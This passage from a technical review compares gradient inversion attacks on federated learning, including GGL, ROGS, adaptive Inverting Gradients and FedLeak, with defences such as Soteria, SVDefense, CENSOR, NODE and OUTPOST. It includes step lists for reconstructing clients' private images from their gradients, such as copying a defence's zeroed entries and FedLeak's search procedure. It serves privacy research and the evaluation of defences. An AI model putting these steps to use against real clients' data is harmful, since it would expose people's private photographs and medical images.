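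This isn't a completely fair test of GGL, which Li and colleagues designed for one image and one local step. Baglin and colleagues note that it comes closer to the true image with single-image batches. But the objection applies to any attack with a strong generator. Such a generator can produce a sharp picture of a dog from the word "dog" alone, so the sharpness of a reconstruction doesn't show how much information about the particular dog leaked.

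Li and colleagues report two cases under Soteria in which the generator produced a misleading reconstruction. In one, the object faced a different way from the original. In the other, the private photograph showed a Bernese mountain dog with a person, and the reconstruction left out the person. They explain that people are not well represented in the generator's images of that breed.

The second failure matters more for privacy because the person is probably the most sensitive part of the photograph. A generator is least reliable on unusual content, which is often what identifies someone. An auditor who judged Soteria by this reconstruction would underestimate the risk if the gradient still contained evidence of the person. In other cases, the auditor could overestimate the risk by mistaking a plausible detail the generator invented for leaked information.

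Even among the images that the generator can produce, the one that best matches the gradient is not always the one closest to the photograph. Li and colleagues compared the gradient mismatch with the LPIPS score for images around their solution and found that the two were lowest for different images. They argue that the difference was too small to protect the photograph.

### Hair, pose and composition are private too

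Li and colleagues do not claim to recover the exact face. They answer the objection by noting that GGL reveals attributes including the person's gender, hair style, hair colour, skin colour and head posture, as well as the background colour. On ImageNet, it reveals the composition of the original picture. Someone who sees that a client holds a photograph of a dark-haired person turned to the left has learned something private, even if the reconstructed face is not a real person's.

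This reply is right about what counts as private, but some of the attributes are weaker evidence than others. Gender was the label in the face test, so the attacker could read it from the last layer's gradient without reconstructing anything, and hair style is partly predictable from gender. Head posture and background colour are better evidence because they can hardly be predicted from the label.

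Suppose 70% of the women in a collection have long hair. An attacker who knows only the label and gives every woman long hair is right 70% of the time. Reconstructions that are right 72% of the time reveal almost nothing more about hair, while 95% would be a serious leak. Li and colleagues show that the attributes match in their examples but do not compare the match rate with the rate from guessing.

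Yue and colleagues studied the same question with ROGS, a second version of their attack that searches BigGAN for a picture of the same class that resembles ROG's reconstruction. In one example, the private photograph showed a Bernese mountain dog standing on grass in the dark. The search began with an image of the same breed running in daylight and ended with one that matched the original dog's posture and had a night background.

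They scored the results by running an image-tagging network on both pictures and dividing the number of shared tags by the number of distinct tags across both. A score of 1 means the tags are identical.

| Photograph | ROG: PSNR | ROG: tag overlap | ROGS: PSNR | ROGS: tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 22.1 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 0.63 |
| Mailbox | 21.3 | 0.43 | 14.5 | 0.60 |
| Robin | 20.8 | 0.25 | 15.3 | 0.60 |
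| Butterfly | 21.3 | 0.31 | 13.9 | 0.58 |

ROGS gets only the label and ROG's reconstruction, so its output can't contain more information about the private photograph than they do. The generator made the content easier for the tagging network to recognise but the pixels less accurate. A person looking at ROG's reconstruction might have recognised the same things.

ROGS failed on photographs with several main objects, and it did not reveal people's identities from their faces. Yue and colleagues suggest that the failure to reveal identities may make the leak less serious in some applications, though a client whose photographs are medical or intimate may reasonably disagree.

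### Separating the leak from the prior

The useful comparison is with an attacker who has the same generator and label but no access to the client's features. Yue and colleagues came close to this by comparing the ROGS images with other photographs of the same ImageNet class, and found an average PSNR of 7.7 dB, an LPIPS of 0.63 and a tag overlap of 0.25.

The ROGS reconstructions scored 14 to 15 dB against the true photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.24 to 0.46 and a tag overlap of about 0.6, so they reveal much more than the class. The comparison covers only four photographs, and Yue and colleagues do not report it separately for Soteria or PRECODE.

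The tag score can also miss a leak. ROG's picture of the robin was a fairly accurate copy, with a PSNR of 20.8 dB, but its tag overlap was 0.25, no higher than that of an unrelated picture of the same class. A baseline comparison is therefore most informative when it uses several scores.

GGL's ImageNet result under Soteria looks much weaker against the same reference figures. Its LPIPS of 0.57 is only slightly better than the reference 0.63, and its PSNR of 6.0 dB is lower than the reference 7.7 dB. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and resolutions, but it suggests that the label could explain much of GGL's advantage over the earlier attacks.

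A more exact version would run the whole attack twice, once with the client's gradient and once with the gradient of a different image from the same class, keeping the defence, generator and search the same. Both reconstructions would then be scored against the client's image. Any similarity in the second run must come from the label, the prior or chance, so the difference between the two scores measures what the client's gradient revealed about this particular image.

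*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar standard for image generators adapted to private data. It defines reconstruction privacy by how much an adversary learns beyond what someone could reconstruct from the prior alone. For example, if the private photographs contain faces along with ordinary trees and cars, only the faces need protection.

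Soteria doesn't hide the label in federated learning, so the right baseline for judging whether it protects features is an attacker who has both the prior and the label. The total leak includes the label, so it should be measured against an attacker who has only the prior. The difference can matter a great deal when the label is a medical diagnosis.

This distinction also limits a conjecture by Yue and colleagues. They suggest that if there is no formal guarantee for the data's attributes and the mutual information between the gradient and the data is not close to zero, an adversary can always find an attack that reveals private information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A gradient that revealed only the label would also have nonzero mutual information with the data, so the conjecture does not imply that an attacker can reconstruct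 the image.

Another useful control is a generator that was not trained on the kind of image under attack. Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces. With no noise on the gradients of the small convolutional network, it reconstructed faces at 41.1 dB, LSUN scenes at 26.0 dB and ImageNet photographs at 27.4 dB. A model of faces can't supply the contents of a room or a street, so those details must have come from the gradient. The gap of about 14 dB between faces and the other images suggests that a prior trained on the right kind of image also helps a great deal.

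The same attack reached only 10.8 dB on faces and 13.5 dB on ImageNet against ResNet-18, the network in Li and colleagues' test, even without noise. Meng and colleagues added noise only to the gradients of face images, where the prior fits the data, so the control doesn't test the attack on defended gradients.

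## Soteria and later defences compared under attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well in a comparison because it makes the model much less useful, or because nobody tested it against the right attack. To address both problems, *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* proposes grouping defences that reduce utility by the same amount, running every available attack against each one, and scoring it by the attack that comes closest to the true images. The published formula takes the maximum error over the attacks, which would select the weakest attack, but the experiments correctly use the minimum.

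The researchers tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained for one epoch. They used Inverting Gradients, the Cocktail Party Attack, a new attack of their own and Robbing the Fed, in which the server deliberately alters the model. They measured utility by the final training loss and reconstruction error by the root mean squared error (RMSE). The table gives some of the results for batches of four. Without a defence, the new attack had an RMSE of 0.15.

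| Defence | Final training loss | Error of Inverting Gradients | Error of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Clipping the gradient to length 4 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Zeroing a random 30% of entries | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Zeroing the smallest 90% of entries | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

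Noise looks like the best defence here against Inverting Gradients, but it ranks lower under stronger attacks, which cut the reconstruction error from 0.31 to about 0.2. Clipping gives almost no protection. Zeroing the smallest entries raises training loss about as much as the weaker noise does but leaves a clearly larger reconstruction error, so the researchers rank it first.

The training losses are too erratic to support fine distinctions. Zeroing 30% of the entries at random gave a loss of 0.55, while zeroing 70% gave 0.28. Pruning's first-place ranking also depends on which four attacks were tested, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as copying the client's zeros into the trial gradient. The paper neither tests nor cites Soteria.

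### Adding recovered features to gradient matching

The new attack tests directly whether features help an attacker who already has the whole gradient:

1. The server adds a fully connected layer of 16,384 neurons before the classifier and gives most of them random weights.
2. It estimates the features entering this layer with the tensor method of Wang and colleagues.
3. It runs gradient matching with an extra penalty of 1 − cos²(f(x′), r̂), where f(x′) are the trial image's features and r̂ the estimated ones. The square is there because the tensor method can't determine the sign of r̂.

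Features of images from the same class are hard to separate, but the attack can still find the space they span, so for larger batches it penalises only the part of f(x′) outside this space. The attack also uses total variation, the client's batch normalisation statistics, and an untrained network that generates the trial image. It scales each layer's contribution to the cosine objective by the number of weights in that layer.

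| Version of the attack | PSNR, 16 images | PSNR, 32 images |
|---|---|---|
| Without layer weighting or features | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| With layer weighting | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| With layer weighting and features | 21.9 | 20.7 |

The recovered features add 1.9 and 0.9 dB, less than the layer weighting in both cases. This makes sense if gradient matching already uses most of the information about the features, so the extra term mainly makes the search easier. The features help more against noise and clipping, but they help little under heavy pruning because the tensor method then recovers them badly.

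The paper's conclusion describes the server as honest but curious, even though a server that inserts a wide layer with random weights has changed the model. The attacker also needs batch normalisation statistics, and *CENSOR* points out that clients in real systems typically don't send them.

### Error bounds for a two-layer network

The same researchers derived bounds on reconstruction error for a network with d inputs, m hidden neurons and random weights, and a client batch of B images. The upper bound is the tensor attack's worst-case error. The lower bound holds for every attack, but assumes that the gradient already contains Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Both leave out constants and logarithms.

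| Defence | Upper bound for the tensor attack | Lower bound for any attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, or two local steps | B√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Extra noise of size σ₀ | (B + σ₀)√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Clipping gradient G to length C | B√(d/m) | σ·max(1, ‖G‖/C)·√(d/m) |
| Dropping a share p of the neurons | B√(d/((1−p)m)) | σ√(d/((1−p)m)) |
| Zeroing the smallest entries | unknown | σ√(d/((1−p̂)m)) |

Dropping 75% of the neurons, for example, doubles both bounds. Clipping doesn't affect the tensor attack at all.

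The researchers' proof gives no bound for pruning because it requires Gaussian weights, and the weights that survive pruning no longer have a Gaussian distribution. The researchers read the missing bound as a sign that pruning works, but it is not evidence of protection.

The lower bound for pruning is more informative, and it suggests the opposite. In this bound, p̂ is the share of the gradient's sensitivity to the images that came from the zeroed entries. The researchers note that pruning zeroes the least sensitive entries first, so p̂ stays small until the client has zeroed a share d/(d+1) of the gradient, where d is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the share is 99.97%. In theory, then, zeroing 90% of the entries should hardly hinder an ideal attacker, and the large errors in the experiments probably reflect weak attacks.

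### Copying the client's zeros

Luo and colleagues tested that possibility on MNIST by attacking each defence with ordinary Inverting Gradients and then with a version adapted to the defence. Against defences that set gradient entries to zero, the adapted attacker copies the client's zeros into every trial gradient, as Generative Gradient Leakage does. Against PRECODE, the attacker searches for the client's random numbers along with the image.

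| Defence | PSNR, ordinary attack | PSNR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria, 80% of the fully connected layer's gradient | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Zeroing the smallest 90% of all entries | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Zeroing the smallest 75% and the largest 5% | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 |

Against Soteria, an attacker who doesn't know the defence recovers an unrecognisable image, while one who does recovers an almost perfect copy. The defence that came first in the earlier ranking fails in the same way.

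Luo and colleagues attacked single CIFAR-10 images in the first round of training a ResNet-18. The adaptive attack reached 24.1 dB against Soteria and 23.9 dB against an undefended client, so Soteria gave no protection. The result was the same on handwritten letters, with 37.1 and 36.9 dB. Soteria did slightly better on motion-sensor readings, raising the MSE from 0.195 to 0.249, and on recorded speech commands, raising it from 0.098 to 0.139.

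The CIFAR-10 result also bears on whether features are the "essential cause" of the leak. ResNet-18 has a single fully connected layer with 512 inputs, and Soteria left the attacker about 100 of them. Nearly all the information must therefore have come from the convolutional gradients, as in Scheliga and colleagues' attack on PRECODE, with some contribution from total variation. An attacker who saw all 512 features did no better. The networks in Sun and colleagues' tests also had only one fully connected layer, so this attack would probably have changed the result of their main experiment.

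PRECODE did worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's reconstructions had an MSE of zero to four decimal places, compared with 0.0056 for the undefended client. PRECODE adds fully connected layers, and once the attacker has found the random numbers, those layers' gradients probably supply more equations for the image. Luo and colleagues did not test Scheliga and colleagues' convolutional version, which adds no such layers.

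*CENSOR* reports measurements that fit the same pattern, although it explains them differently. It tested attacks on ResNet-18 networks with random weights, one image at a time. On CIFAR-10, Soteria reduced the PSNR of reconstructions from Inverting Gradients from 26.3 to 12.5 dB, but only from 30.4 to 29.3 dB for GIAS, an attack that searches both the latent vector and the weights of an image generator. On ImageNet, GIFD, which searches a generator's intermediate features, reached 20.6 dB against Soteria, compared with 21.4 dB without a defence.

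*CENSOR* attributes this to Soteria's design, claiming that Soteria inverts a dummy image by optimisation and so can't anticipate an attacker with a generator. But Soteria computes its scores from derivatives, without inverting a dummy image. *CENSOR*'s own formulas suggest a simpler reason, since only the one for generator attacks applies the defence to the trial gradient. Luo and colleagues' results support this reason, because copying the zeros was enough without a generator.

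### SVDefense: sending a simplified gradient

From these failures, Luo and colleagues concluded that a defence should change every entry of the gradient and do so irreversibly. SVDefense relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products of two vectors, ordered by size. Each term's size is its singular value. Dropping the small terms gives a simpler matrix close to the original. After local training, the client treats each layer's update as follows:

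1. Multiply each output channel's row by the row's own length, so that channels with large gradients count for more.
2. Decompose the result and compute the entropy e of the squared singular values. The entropy is low when a few terms dominate.
3. Keep the largest terms until they account for more than a share T = 1 − exp(−0.3e) of the sum of the squared singular values, and drop the rest.
4. Send the remaining terms, the row lengths and e to the server, which undoes the multiplication in step 1.

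An entropy of 5 gives a threshold of 78%, and an entropy of 2 gives 45%. Luo and colleagues chose this rule because they found that batches dominated by a few classes, which have lower entropy, are easier to reconstruct, so clients with such batches should send less.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 12.5 dB against SVDefense, about the same as against Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.03, but SVDefense preserved more utility. On the speech task, the final accuracy was 79.9% with SVDefense, 78.0% with no defence and 53.5% with Gaussian noise. SVDefense also beat the undefended model on the other three tasks. Part of that gain comes from a new way of averaging the clients' updates, which the undefended model didn't have, so the results don't show that dropping terms leaves accuracy unharmed. SVDefense also reduced communication time by 24–49%.

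The privacy comparison is uneven because Luo and colleagues used adaptive attacks on Soteria, PRECODE and the pruning defences but ordinary Inverting Gradients on SVDefense. They also tried a stronger attack, which trains a network on similar data to turn defended gradients back into images. It reached 14.3 dB against SVDefense and 15.6 to 17.6 dB against four other defences. They did not report an attack that simplifies each trial gradient as SVDefense does before comparing it with the client's, which would be the obvious equivalent of copying the zeros.

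SVDefense also leaves the features that Soteria was meant to protect exposed when the gradient comes from a single image. In that case, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer is a single outer product, δrᵀ. The client has to keep at least one term, so it sends this gradient unchanged, and the server can recover the features up to scale. In a ResNet-18 these features are hard to turn back into an image, which may be why the attack failed anyway. In ConvBig, the first fully connected layer would reveal 5,184 features that are only two convolutions from the pixels.

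The row lengths also leak information to the server, because each is the exact length of one channel's original gradient. An attack could try to match these lengths.

Luo and colleagues offer a theorem as support, but it only sets an upper bound on the attacker's error, which is ε without the defence and at most ε plus some amount with it. The actual error may not increase, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any protection.

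### CENSOR: updates at right angles to the gradient

CENSOR replaces the gradient with a random update orthogonal to it. For each layer, the client draws a random vector, removes the part that lies along the true gradient, and rescales the rest to the true gradient's length. The client generates 20 such updates for the whole model, tests each on its own data, and sends the one that lowers the loss most.

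The CENSOR paper tests an adaptive attacker who generates random updates the way CENSOR does and averages them, a standard method for cancelling out a defender's randomness. This raised GIFD's PSNR on ImageNet only from 13.3 to 13.4 dB. The test was weak because averaging helps when the random updates are centred on the true gradient, and CENSOR's updates have no component along it, so averaging them does not recover it.

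A better attacker would look for an image whose gradient is perpendicular to the client's update in every layer and has the same length. That gives only two equations per layer, or perhaps a hundred in a ResNet-18, which is far too few to determine a photograph. But if the server has a list of possible images, it can compute the gradient of each one and identify the true image, because only that image will satisfy all the equations exactly. The paper warns that other defences are open to this kind of matching.

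An update that contains so little information about the image also contains little information about how to improve the model. With 100 clients holding uneven mixes of classes, CENSOR reached about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 rounds, the same as ordinary training. But CENSOR is designed for use only in the first few epochs. When Luo and colleagues kept it on throughout, accuracy fell by 8 to 18 points, depending on the task. When they turned it off after five epochs and attacked the later gradients, they recovered MNIST images at 16.4 dB.

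In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) prove that a step perpendicular to the gradient can never lower a convex loss. They also report that an error in CENSOR's code gives its supposedly perpendicular updates a positive component along the true gradient, and that training may fail once the error is corrected.

The published pseudocode can also leave a client unprotected. It starts with the true gradient as the best candidate and replaces it only if one of 20 random candidates lowers the loss. If none does, the client sends its true gradient. With a convex loss, this would happen every time. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens in practice.

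### NODE: keeping the gradient and adding perpendicular noise

Ren and Zhang describe every defence of this kind as a function C that turns the true gradient g into the one the client sends. For ordinary noise, C adds a random vector, and for Soteria it applies a mask. They require that C leave the model's final loss nearly unchanged, and that every image that would produce the altered gradient be far from the true image.

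Their convergence condition requires the average altered gradient to keep a component along the true gradient that is at least a fixed fraction of the true gradient's length. CENSOR, as described, fails this condition, and Soteria can fail it by zeroing the features that matter for the loss.

The privacy condition has the same weakness as Soteria's certified distance, because it covers only an attacker who treats the altered gradient as the true one. Ren and Zhang's bound would guarantee a large distance for a client that doubled its gradient, but Inverting Gradients compares only gradient directions, so the doubling would not affect it.

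The same paper's defence, NODE, adds random noise perpendicular to the gradient g, scaled so that the result has a fixed cosine similarity α with g. The noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient at α = 0.2 and 9.9 times as long at α = 0.1. In a model with millions of weights, any random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient anyway, so NODE differs from ordinary noise mainly in that its noise shrinks with the gradient during training and doesn't overwhelm the small gradients near the end.

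On CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-18 reached 91.2% accuracy. With NODE, it reached 90.3% at α = 0.2 and 89.3% at α = 0.1. With ordinary noise, it reached 87.1% and 85.1% at the two strengths tested. Ren and Zhang used five existing attacks, none of which took account of NODE.

They also claim that NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary noise. This can't be right, because the altered gradient g′ always satisfies g′·g = ‖g‖². A server with a candidate image can compute its gradient and check the equation, which will generally fail if the candidate isn't the client's image. Differential privacy is supposed to prevent the server from being this certain.

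### What Soteria costs

Ren and Zhang also provide the best independent figures for how much Soteria reduces accuracy. They trained with three clients, batches of 16 and one local step per round. Soteria lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.2% to 89.0% on chest X-rays. Sun and colleagues had reported no loss of accuracy at the settings that stopped their attacks.

Computing time is a much bigger obstacle. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took 84 seconds without a defence, 103 with NODE and 9,349 (about 2.6 hours) with Soteria. Luo and colleagues considered Soteria impractical to run at every training step, so they left it out of their accuracy and speed tests and their ImageNet tests.

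Four of the defences that Ren and Zhang tested were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy, so the rule from the start of this section applies to them directly. The table gives SSIM, where lower is better for the defender. Dual gradient pruning zeroes both the largest and the smallest gradient entries.

| Defence | Accuracy | Mean SSIM over five attacks | SSIM of the strongest attack |
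|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Zeroing the smallest 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 89.5% | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Soteria is the worst of the four defences when results are averaged over the attacks, but second best under the strongest attack. Pruning, which did best in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, comes last under the strongest attack. The rankings differ because of CI-Net, an attack that generates the trial images with a large untrained network.

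Soteria's second place is doubtful, however. Ren and Zhang also scored CI-Net's images with FSIM, another similarity measure, and Soteria's 0.986 is slightly worse than the undefended client's 0.984, which conflicts with its SSIM ranking. The FSIM table also lists the same mean and standard deviation for Soteria on chest X-rays and ImageNet, which looks like a copying error. On chest X-rays, even SSIM shows no protection against CI-Net, with 0.96 for Soteria and 0.95 for no defence.

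### Why the figures can't be ranked across papers

The table collects the results that include Soteria, an undefended client and a newer defence. The networks are all versions of ResNet-18.

| Source | Data and score | Attack | No defence | Soteria | Newer defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PSNR | Inverting Gradients, copying Soteria's zeros | 23.9 | 24.1 | SVDefense: 12.5 (ordinary attack) |
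| *CENSOR* | CIFAR-10, PSNR | Inverting Gradients | 26.3 | 12.5 | CENSOR: 10.3 |
| *CENSOR* | CIFAR-10, PSNR | GIAS | 30.4 | 29.3 | CENSOR: 11.0 |
| *CENSOR* | ImageNet, PSNR | GIFD | 21.4 | 20.6 | CENSOR: 13.3 |
| Ren and Zhang | CIFAR-10, SSIM | Inverting Gradients | 0.47 | 0.19 | NODE, α = 0.1: 0.03 |
| Ren and Zhang | CIFAR-10, SSIM | CI-Net | 0.99 | 0.41 | NODE, α = 0.1: 0.08 |

Even the undefended baselines differ between studies. Inverting Gradients reached 26.3 dB in one study and 23.9 dB in another, although both used the same data, the same type of network and one image per gradient. The CENSOR study attacked ten images and kept the best of four attempts at each, while Luo and colleagues attacked 128 randomly chosen images. Ren and Zhang replaced ReLU with sigmoid activations, which make a network easier to attack.

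The largest difference is in what the attacker knew. Soteria in the second row and SVDefense in the first both have a PSNR of 12.5 dB, but this doesn't show that they protect equally well, because Soteria's score is from an attacker who ignored its zeros. The first row shows how much protection was left when the attacker copied those zeros. Nobody has yet reported the corresponding test for SVDefense.

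## Whether the attacks work in ordinary federated training

Most of the attacks that got past Soteria worked under easy conditions, with one image, one local step and a network that had little or no training. Yue and colleagues' attack is the main exception. A client that trains for longer on more data may already be safe, and would then have no reason to use a defence.

### The case that production training is already safe

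Wang, Hugh and Li (2023), in *More than Enough is Too Much*, compare the conditions in attack papers with those they consider normal in production. In their normal setting, 100 clients hold uneven mixes of classes, and the server selects ten per round. Each selected client makes five passes over its data in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.01. A client with 500 CIFAR-10 images therefore takes about 80 steps per round.

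The server sees only the total change to the model after the client's local training steps, and momentum, weight decay and changing learning rates make that change a poor estimate of a gradient. To replay the client's training instead, the server would have to know all these settings and the labels, and labels are harder to infer when many images share a class.

Wang, Hugh and Li also found that the code of DLG and several later attacks replaced the network's initial weights with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. PyTorch's default range is ±1/√n for a layer with n inputs, which is ±0.014 for ConvBig's first fully connected layer, or 36 times narrower. Widely spread weights make the gradients larger and more informative. In DLG tests on single CIFAR-10 images, wide weights allowed good reconstructions from some starting points, default weights gave noisy ones, and a pretrained network gave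 hardly recognisable images. The paper's abstract describes narrow weights as the risk, but its experiments show that wide weights are.

However, they did not attack clients that trained under their production settings. Their main reconstruction tests used at most 16 images, in the first round, with wide initial weights. The table gives the SSIM of reconstructions from an attack that used Geiping and colleagues' cosine objective. OUTPOST is Wang, Hugh and Li's own defence.

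| Data | Client's training | No defence | Soteria | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | One image, one step | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST | Two images, one per step | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | One image, one step | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 images, one step | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without a defence, the attack recovered only one of the 16 images. It would probably fail after 80 steps on 500 images, but it used L-BFGS, the optimiser that Geiping and colleagues found unreliable, so the result is weak evidence about stronger attacks. Soteria's scores are also inflated, because the attacker tried to match the layer that Soteria had altered.

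### OUTPOST

Because they considered the threat small, Wang, Hugh and Li designed OUTPOST to be cheap. At local step i, the client perturbs its gradient with probability 1/(1 + 0.1i), and it always perturbs the first step. Over 80 steps, this means about 22 perturbed gradients. For each of them, the client does the following in every layer:

1. Compute the variance of the layer's weights, as a measure of how much the gradient is likely to leak.
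2. Set the smallest 80% of the gradient entries to zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the 40% of entries with the highest Fisher information, an estimate of how much each weight matters to the model. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.8 times the variance from step 1.

On CIFAR-10, OUTPOST reduced accuracy by 2.19% and increased training time by 1.47%, while Soteria made training about ten times longer. Soteria is therefore hard to justify for a client that accepts the sceptics' diagnosis.

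The evidence that OUTPOST protects images is weaker than these figures suggest, because the amount of noise it adds depends on the spread of the weights. With the wide initial weights used in the reconstruction tests, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.067. With PyTorch's default weights in ConvBig's first fully connected layer, it would be about 0.00005, or 1,300 times smaller. The gradients would be smaller too, so OUTPOST might still work, but these tests don't show that it does.

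### Labels and batch statistics

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the attack by Geiping and colleagues relied on unrealistic assumptions, because the attacker was given the labels and batch normalisation statistics of the private images. When the attacker had to estimate the statistics, reconstructions of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost detail, and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph was unrecognisable. A client can keep these statistics private without any drawback. Huang and colleagues still considered batches smaller than 32 unsafe, but they did not test Soteria.

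These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer attacks need neither assumption. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that infers the labels from the gradient and uses no batch statistics. It recovered every label in ImageNet batches of 32 and 92% of the labels in batches of 128. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so few images in a batch share a label, and a client with only two classes would be a harder test.

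Another problem is batch normalisation, which uses the current batch's statistics during training and stored averages during evaluation. Wang, Hugh and Li report in the extended version of their paper (2024) that the code of Inverting Gradients and GradInversion computed the client's gradient in evaluation mode, although real clients compute it in training mode. When they corrected this, Inverting Gradients failed completely on untrained 18-layer and 152-layer residual networks.

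Pretrained versions of these networks leaked a little. The reconstructions sometimes showed a red round object or a four-legged animal, though not always in the right number. When the client used all its images in every batch, more epochs seemed to increase the leak, especially in the larger network. More local training therefore limits the leak mainly when the client's steps use different images.

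### Which attacks survive practical conditions

Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of attacks in their 2025 USENIX Security survey. They count a reconstruction as unrecognisable if its LPIPS exceeds 0.1. With four CIFAR-10 images in a single batch, reconstructions from gradient matching had an LPIPS of 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. When the client instead split its data into ten small batches, the LPIPS was about 0.14 whether or not the attacker knew the client's training settings.

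The attacks that succeeded did so on images smaller than 64×64 pixels, in batches of fewer than 30, and in the early rounds of training. Du and colleagues attribute the failures to the gradients that extra local steps add and to the extra unknowns in larger batches. Training also makes the gradient change more abruptly when the image changes, so the search for the original image gets stuck more easily. Attacks that used a generator worked better on large images but did badly on images unlike the photographs they were trained on. They also lost detail, such as the time shown on a clock whose outline they had reconstructed.

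The survey also states that passive analytical attacks can recover only single images from shallow networks. The peeling attack has since recovered batches of 128 images, though only from networks that begin with a fully connected layer.

Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier built from blocks of parallel convolutions, using only the gradient of its first such block. This block has 2.27% of the network's weights, but its gradient gave better reconstructions than the whole gradient, with an LPIPS of 0.088 compared with 0.205. For Inception-v3, a similar network, the scores were 0.086 and 0.267. The attacker used no gradient from a fully connected layer, so hiding the features in such a layer would not have stopped this attack. The results also show that a poor search can fail to use the extra information in a full gradient.

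Du and colleagues recommend defending with simple changes to the finished update. Quantisation, which stores each gradient entry with fewer bits, gave the best balance of accuracy and protection. With two bits per entry, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 lost at most 5% of its accuracy, and the attacks failed by the 0.1 standard, though Yue and colleagues' attack came close at 0.117. Many systems already quantise updates to save bandwidth, so a client could try this before adopting Soteria. Du and colleagues did not test Soteria or PRECODE, so their survey gives no direct comparison.

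Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, also find passive gradient matching practical but weak. They advise clients to use large batches and several local steps, avoid sigmoid activations, and check the model for tampering. They suggest that clients who follow this advice need not worry about current attacks.

### A stronger passive attack

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because of poor searches. They ran iDLG on single images and found that its final gradients were still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true ones. Adding clearly visible noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, so the search had stopped far from a solution. Restarting it or temporarily raising its learning rate hardly helped.

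Their attack, FedLeak, changes the search as follows:

1. Infer the labels and start from random images.
2. Compute the trial gradient and select the half of its entries with the largest magnitudes.
3. Compare only these entries with the client's, using both absolute distance and cosine similarity. Add total variation and a penalty on large activations.
4. Repeat the calculation at a second point a small distance away and blend the two search directions. This approximates a penalty on steep regions, where the search is unstable.
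5. Update the images and return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10 batches of 32, matching a selected half of the gradient entries gave 21.3 dB, compared with 15.1 dB for matching all of them. An attack takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

Fan and colleagues based their test conditions on a review of published applications, mostly medical, and software libraries. They found that batches typically had 16 to 64 examples and that clients usually took one step or made one pass over their data. In the main tests, 100 clients trained a ten-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers ran the attacks every 2,000 rounds up to round 10,000, so the results cover later rounds as well as early ones.

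With one local step, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 20.1 dB on ImageNet batches of 16 and 19.0 dB on batches of 64. Microscope images of lung and colon tissue were the hardest to reconstruct. The table gives the PSNR on these images for batches of 16.

| Local steps | Images used | Inverting Gradients | ROGS | FedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
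| 12 | 192 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |

Three volunteers also compared the reconstructions with the original images and found a strong match in content for 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions, against 0.35% for ROGS. If FedLeak's rate holds across a client's 192 images, about 39 would leak in one round.

### FedLeak against the defences

Fan and colleagues then tested Soteria, OUTPOST and other defences on the tissue images at several strengths. An undefended model reached about 90% accuracy with one local step and 85% with 12. Fan and colleagues consider an image safe at 10 dB. With 12 steps, a defence could degrade FedLeak's reconstructions to that level only by lowering accuracy to around 50%. With one step, quantisation also did so, but accuracy fell to 10%.

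These results suggest that Soteria doesn't protect a client while keeping accuracy acceptable. There is some doubt about which defence was tested, because the list of defences cites the GradDefense paper for Soteria, and GradDefense adds noise to all layers. The tests also combined Soteria at 50% pruning with differential privacy. FedLeak still recovered some content when the privacy parameter ε (smaller values mean more noise) was 1,000 or more, and failed only at 100 or below. FedLeak does not copy Soteria's zeros, so a version that did might recover more.

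Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, did better. FedLeak became much weaker with two clients per round and failed with three, which had 576 images between them. The protocol took 702 seconds per client in each round, while local training took 2.6 seconds. Relative to training, this is even slower than Soteria was in Ren and Zhang's tests, but secure aggregation doesn't alter the total update, so it is a better use of computing time for a client that needs protection.

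### What the two sides measure

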